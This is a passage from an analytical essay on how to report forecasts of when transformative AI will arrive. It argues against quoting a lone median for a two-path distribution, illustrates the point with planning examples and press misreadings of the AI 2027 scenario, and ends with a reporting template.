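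Training researchers is worth more than the plan for 2038 on either path. But a foundation that had heard only the median of the two-path example, which is 2038, might well choose that plan. It can use the test to catch this mistake without assigning probabilities to the paths.

The test also shows how precisely the foundation needs to estimate the probability of the fast path. At 50%, spending early has an expected value of 65 and splitting the money has 62.5, so choosing the wrong plan loses only 2.5. At 20%, the values are 44 and 58, so the wrong choice loses 14. The best plan changes between 44% and 46%, but the two plans are worth almost the same there, so working out which figure is right would waste time.

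For the Mark I shell, the decision was whether to give plants a way to put water on the floor. One improvement the NRC considered was an extra water supply for the containment's sprays. In the two cases above, three experts thought the shell would hold with or without water, two thought it would fail either way, and one thought water would save it. If the water supply is cheap and harmless, no expert's model gives a reason to reject it, so the NRC can install it without weighting the experts. If it is expensive or might cause a dangerous steam explosion, the decision depends on how likely it is that water would save the shell. The fact that one expert in six thought so doesn't give that probability, so further research on the physics was most valuable here.

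The foundation should also check how its preferred plan would do on a path that nobody has listed, and consider waiting. By 2030 it may know much more about which path is true, so a plan it can change then may be preferable to one that does slightly better on today's probabilities.

Very large losses are harder to handle. Suppose taking a precaution means a loss of 10, while skipping it means a loss of 1,000 if the fast path is true and nothing otherwise. The precaution is then worth taking if the fast path's probability is above 1%. Someone sure of the slow path might put that probability at 0.5% or 3%, and no panel or scoring method can distinguish between those estimates. The ACRS's advice on pipe breaks fits such a case, and following it would mean choosing the option that is safe under every method of combining the experts if that option is affordable, and justifying the decision if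 it isn't.

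## Reporting the result without hiding the split

Whether or not the analyst combines the paths, most readers will ask for a year, and the usual answer is the median. In the two-path example, a reader who hears only "2038" doesn't learn that:

- transformative AI has a 47% chance of arriving by 2035
- it has only a 3.5% chance of arriving within three years of 2038, compared with 43% within three years of 2032
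- half the experts may be sure of the fast path and half of the slow one, or all of them may be undecided
- "never" was or wasn't among the possible answers
- the median will jump to 2062 if nothing has happened by 2036.

Adding a range helps somewhat, but it doesn't show that the forecast has two peaks. In the example, the middle 80% runs from 2030 to 2069. Most people who hear "2038, probably between 2030 and 2069" will picture a single hump around 2038 with a long tail.

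### What it costs to plan for the median

Suppose a ministry can pay for one centre to test dangerous AI systems. The centre stays useful for six years, after which its equipment and its staff's knowledge are out of date. It is worth nothing if transformative AI arrives before it opens or after those six years. The value of each plan is then the probability of arrival while the centre is useful:

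| Plan | Useful | Probability of arrival in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For the fast path | 2029–2035 | 43% |
| For the median | 2035–2041 | 3.5% |
| For the slow path | 2059–2065 | 15% |
| Split: two half-size centres | Both the fast-path and slow-path periods | 58%, worth 29% at half size |

The plan for the median is the worst by a wide margin. It would be good if the forecast were a single bell curve centred on 2038 with a standard deviation of 5 years, because it would have a 45% chance of being useful.

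The split is better than the plan for the fast path only if a half-size centre can do more than about three-quarters of the work of a full-size one. The ministry could also open the early centre and wait until the 2030s to decide on a later one.

Timing matters less for things that last. If the centre lasted 30 years, opening it in 2029 would give it a 64% chance of being useful, compared with 36% for 2035 and 32% for 2059. The 2035 plan, based on the median, is no longer the worst, but it is still far behind the 2029 plan.

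Planning for the median date minimizes expected harm if the harm from a mistake is proportional to the number of years between the planned date and the real one. But the median's advantage in the example is tiny. A plan for 2038, the median, misses by 15.0 years on average, a plan for 2047 by 15.1 and a plan for 2032 by 15.8. Harm is rarely proportional in real plans anyway, since being five years late for transformative AI is usually much worse than being five years early.

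### How readers took AI 2027

The best-documented misunderstanding of a single forecast year concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published on 3 April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year after it automates coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like.

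Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when work on the *AI 2027* scenario began in early 2024, but it moved to 2028 two months before publication. Lifland's median was 2031 by then. *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch-day post on Astral Codex Ten by co-author Scott Alexander, openly explained that the team kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, or mode, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which presumably means about a one in five chance of things going at least that fast.

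Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that moving the events by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting. He also said the team wrote two endings partly because it worried that a single one would make it look more confident than it was.

Lifland also described a problem with building a story out of the most likely outcomes. Suppose a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month, although it has a 52% chance of happening within two years. Similarly, even the most likely year for AGI can be one in which it probably won't arrive.

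Many readers nevertheless took 2027 as the prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario's foreword, saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built and that 2027 had been their most likely year, though their medians had been somewhat later. Soon afterwards they released a new forecasting model, and the press reported a retreat. A Guardian story, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, began by saying that Kokotajlo "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that the team now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

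The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new medians or new model output, and some had attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast that used Lifland's settings. The team admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but comparing medians with medians gives a smaller change. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved about three and a half years, from 2031 to the start of 2035.

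The model's website added to the confusion by giving a third kind of date, calculated by setting every input to its median. That date can be far from the model's median result. Suppose three independent stages must happen in sequence, and each has a 60% chance of taking 2 years and a 40% chance of taking 20. The median for each stage is 2 years, so the median inputs give a total of 6 years. But all three stages are short only 22% of the time, and the median total is 24 years.

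The forecasts then moved back toward 2027. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians for AI at the level of top experts about a year and a half earlier. In November, Lifland and colleagues published an update whose title said that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". The team had considered 2027 a serious possibility throughout, but people who followed only the headlines saw the forecast go from 2027 to the 2030s and back to 2027.

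Readers can easily repeat this misreading, even though the November update gives only a 35–65% chance that AI at the level of top experts arrives before 2028. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. In his introduction to the conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, Patel wrote that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". In the conversation, Kokotajlo called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and said that a large acceleration would more likely than not follow. If each step is only a little more likely than not, the probability of both can easily be below 50%.

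### One broad hump

In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that we should stop debating whether timelines are short or long and adopt broad ones. One reason is that well-informed people disagree so much. Anyone with a narrow range has to believe that people who disagree with it are very unlikely to be right, even though many of them know things from other fields that no single person can assess. The other reason is that many of these well-informed people have broad distributions themselves.

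Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, is Ord's main example. Ord divides Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution, the one with a peak in 2028 and a median of 2030, by US presidential term:

| Term | Probability of arrival |
| --- | --- |
| Current | 28% |
| Next | 35% |
| The one after | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The next term is the most likely, but planning only for it would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved earlier. In March he gave a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, and even the lowest figure in the November update is 35% before 2028. The comparison is rough, because the November figures apply only if there is no deliberate slowdown.

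Ord thinks that part of the dispute comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. People who worry about AI emphasize that it could transform the world within a few years, while more conservative people emphasize that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true of Ord's own forecast. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's headline dates, for example, sound far apart, but according to Patel, they agreed that the gap between their probabilities of an intelligence explosion before 2029 isn't huge, and that society needs a workable plan in either case.

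A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees roughly a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. Because the range of plausible arrival dates is broad, Ord concludes that people working on AI risk probably do too little work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as founding a field or training students, while governments do too little to prepare for early arrival.

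People can also misuse a wide range. Ord expects some ministers to hear that experts are uncertain and then believe whichever date suits them, like a mayor who ignores a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year because it probably won't.

### Two worlds

A forecaster who takes the split between paths seriously will find Ord's picture incomplete. On this view, the two paths are two possible worlds, and forecasting which one we live in is more useful than forecasting dates.

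The difference affects plans even when both forecasts are broad. In the two-path example, a project that delivers results in 2032 has a 75% chance of being in time. The chance is 50% for a project that delivers in 2037 and 48% for one that delivers in 2047. Once a project is too late for the fast path, taking another ten years barely lowers its chance of being in time. With one broad hump, each extra decade lowers that chance more, so the same project might not be worth the wait.

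Ord's division by presidential term would not show this. For the two-path example, the four rows would be 3%, 31%, 15% and 50%, and the "later" row would contain most of the trough and the whole second peak. A table like this needs to continue until its dated rows cover all the probability.

Thinking in two worlds also gives people a reason to track indicators like the software projects described earlier.

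Dividing the forecast into only two worlds may be too simple. Suppose the slow half of the example is made up of five equally likely kinds of delay, centred on 2037, 2043, 2050, 2060 and 2072, with standard deviations of 3, 4, 5, 7 and 10 years. The combined density then falls steadily after 2032, with no second peak. The forecast has much the same shape as Ord's, although half the probability still belongs to a narrow fast path.

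Whether one peak or two is the better description depends largely on what could cause a delay. If there are many possible obstacles that would take very different amounts of time to overcome, Ord's single hump is better. If most of the delay would come from one missing idea followed by a long build-up, there should be two peaks with a trough between them. The distributions Ord reproduces can't show which is right, because a smooth curve can hide a trough, as it can in the survey answers.

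An analyst doesn't have to choose a picture before reporting, since readers who prefer one hump can add up the paths themselves.

### The case for keeping the median

The median is still worth reporting. It is a single number that most readers understand after one sentence of explanation. A few enormous answers, like those that produced a mean of 784,000 years in the 2023 survey, hardly affect it.

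The median is also the easiest statistic to follow over time. The AI Futures Project used medians to reconstruct its members' AGI forecasts because it had more past data on medians than on any other statistic. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 in late 2020, 2027 at the end of 2022, and the end of 2030 in January 2026. An analyst who stopped publishing medians would interrupt many such records.

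But the team guessed the early medians in that record, 2070 for 2018 and 2050 for early 2020, from the chances Kokotajlo gave of human-level AI by 2040. He put the chance at 30% in 2018 and raised it to 40% in early 2020. A rise of ten percentage points therefore appears as a shift of 20 years in his median. Some of the later medians are also for different events, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs.

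When there are two peaks, a small change of opinion can move the median by many years. In the two-path example, lowering the fast path's probability from 55% to 45% moves the median from 2034 to 2051, but the probability of arrival by 2040 falls only from 55% to 45%. Probabilities for fixed years are as easy to compare over time as medians if the analyst keeps the same years and the same definition of transformative AI.

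The median works best as one part of a longer report. An analyst should also give the probability that transformative AI arrives within a few years of the median date, so that readers can see when that date falls in the trough between the two peaks.

### A template

The report can start with a table that gives both the probability by set years and a rough plot of the density. For the two-path example, with one block for about every two percentage points:

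| Period | Probability | Density | Arrival by the end of the period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2030 | 8% | ████ | 8% |
| 2030–2035 | 39% | ███████████████████ | 47% |
| 2035–2040 | 3.5% | ██ | 50% |
| 2040–2045 | 0.7% | | 51% |
| 2045–2050 | 2.5% | █ | 53% |
| 2050–2055 | 6% | ███ | 60% |
| 2055–2060 | 11% | █████ | 70% |
| 2060–2065 | 12% | ██████ | 82% |
| 2065–2070 | 10% | █████ | 92% |
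| 2070–2075 | 5% | ███ | 97% |
| 2075–2080 | 2% | █ | 99% |
| After 2080 | 0.6% | | 100% |

Equal periods matter because merging the years from 2035 to 2060 into one row would give that row 23% of the probability and hide the trough.

The rest fits in a second table. This version assumes that the forecast comes from 20 experts in two equal camps:

| Item | Entry for the two-path example |
| --- | --- |
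| Event | AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, dated by the change itself and not by the first system capable of causing it |
| Conditions | None; the dates allow for deliberate slowdowns |
| Fast path | Current methods are enough. Probability 50%, middle 80% from 2029 to 2034 |
| Slow path | A new idea is needed. Probability 50%, middle 80% from 2051 to 2072 |
| Never, or a path not on the list | 0%, because the example leaves both out |
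| Individual experts | Arrival by 2045: ten say almost 100%, ten say about 2% |
| Pooling rule | Linear pool with equal weights |
| Median | 2038, with a 3.5% chance of arrival within three years of it |
| If nothing has happened by 2036 | The fast path falls to 2% and the median moves to 2062 |

A 0% for "never" in a real forecast should make readers suspicious, because it usually means that nobody asked about that possibility. The entry on conditions is there because forecasts like the November update would have later dates if they allowed for a deliberate slowdown.

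The entry on individual experts shows whether the experts disagree with each other or are each undecided. If all 20 experts gave the paths even odds, that entry would read "all say about 51%", and every other entry could stay the same. A larger panel needs the plot of individual answers described earlier.

Readers need to know which pooling rule the analyst used, because the rules compared earlier give medians from 2032 to 2062 for the same two camps. If another reasonable rule would remove one of the peaks, the analyst should say so in the same entry.

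When there is room for only one sentence, the analyst should keep the event, the disagreement, and the probabilities before, during and after the trough:

> Experts are split over when AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Their combined forecast gives a 49% chance before 2036, a 47% chance after 2050, and only a 4% chance in between.

For an undecided panel, the wording changes from "Experts are split over" to "Experts are unsure". If the summary has to be shorter, the median is the first thing to cut, followed by the dates within each path. If an editor will print only one number, "a 47% chance by 2035" is better than "2038", because readers can see from it how likely they are to need their preparations soon.
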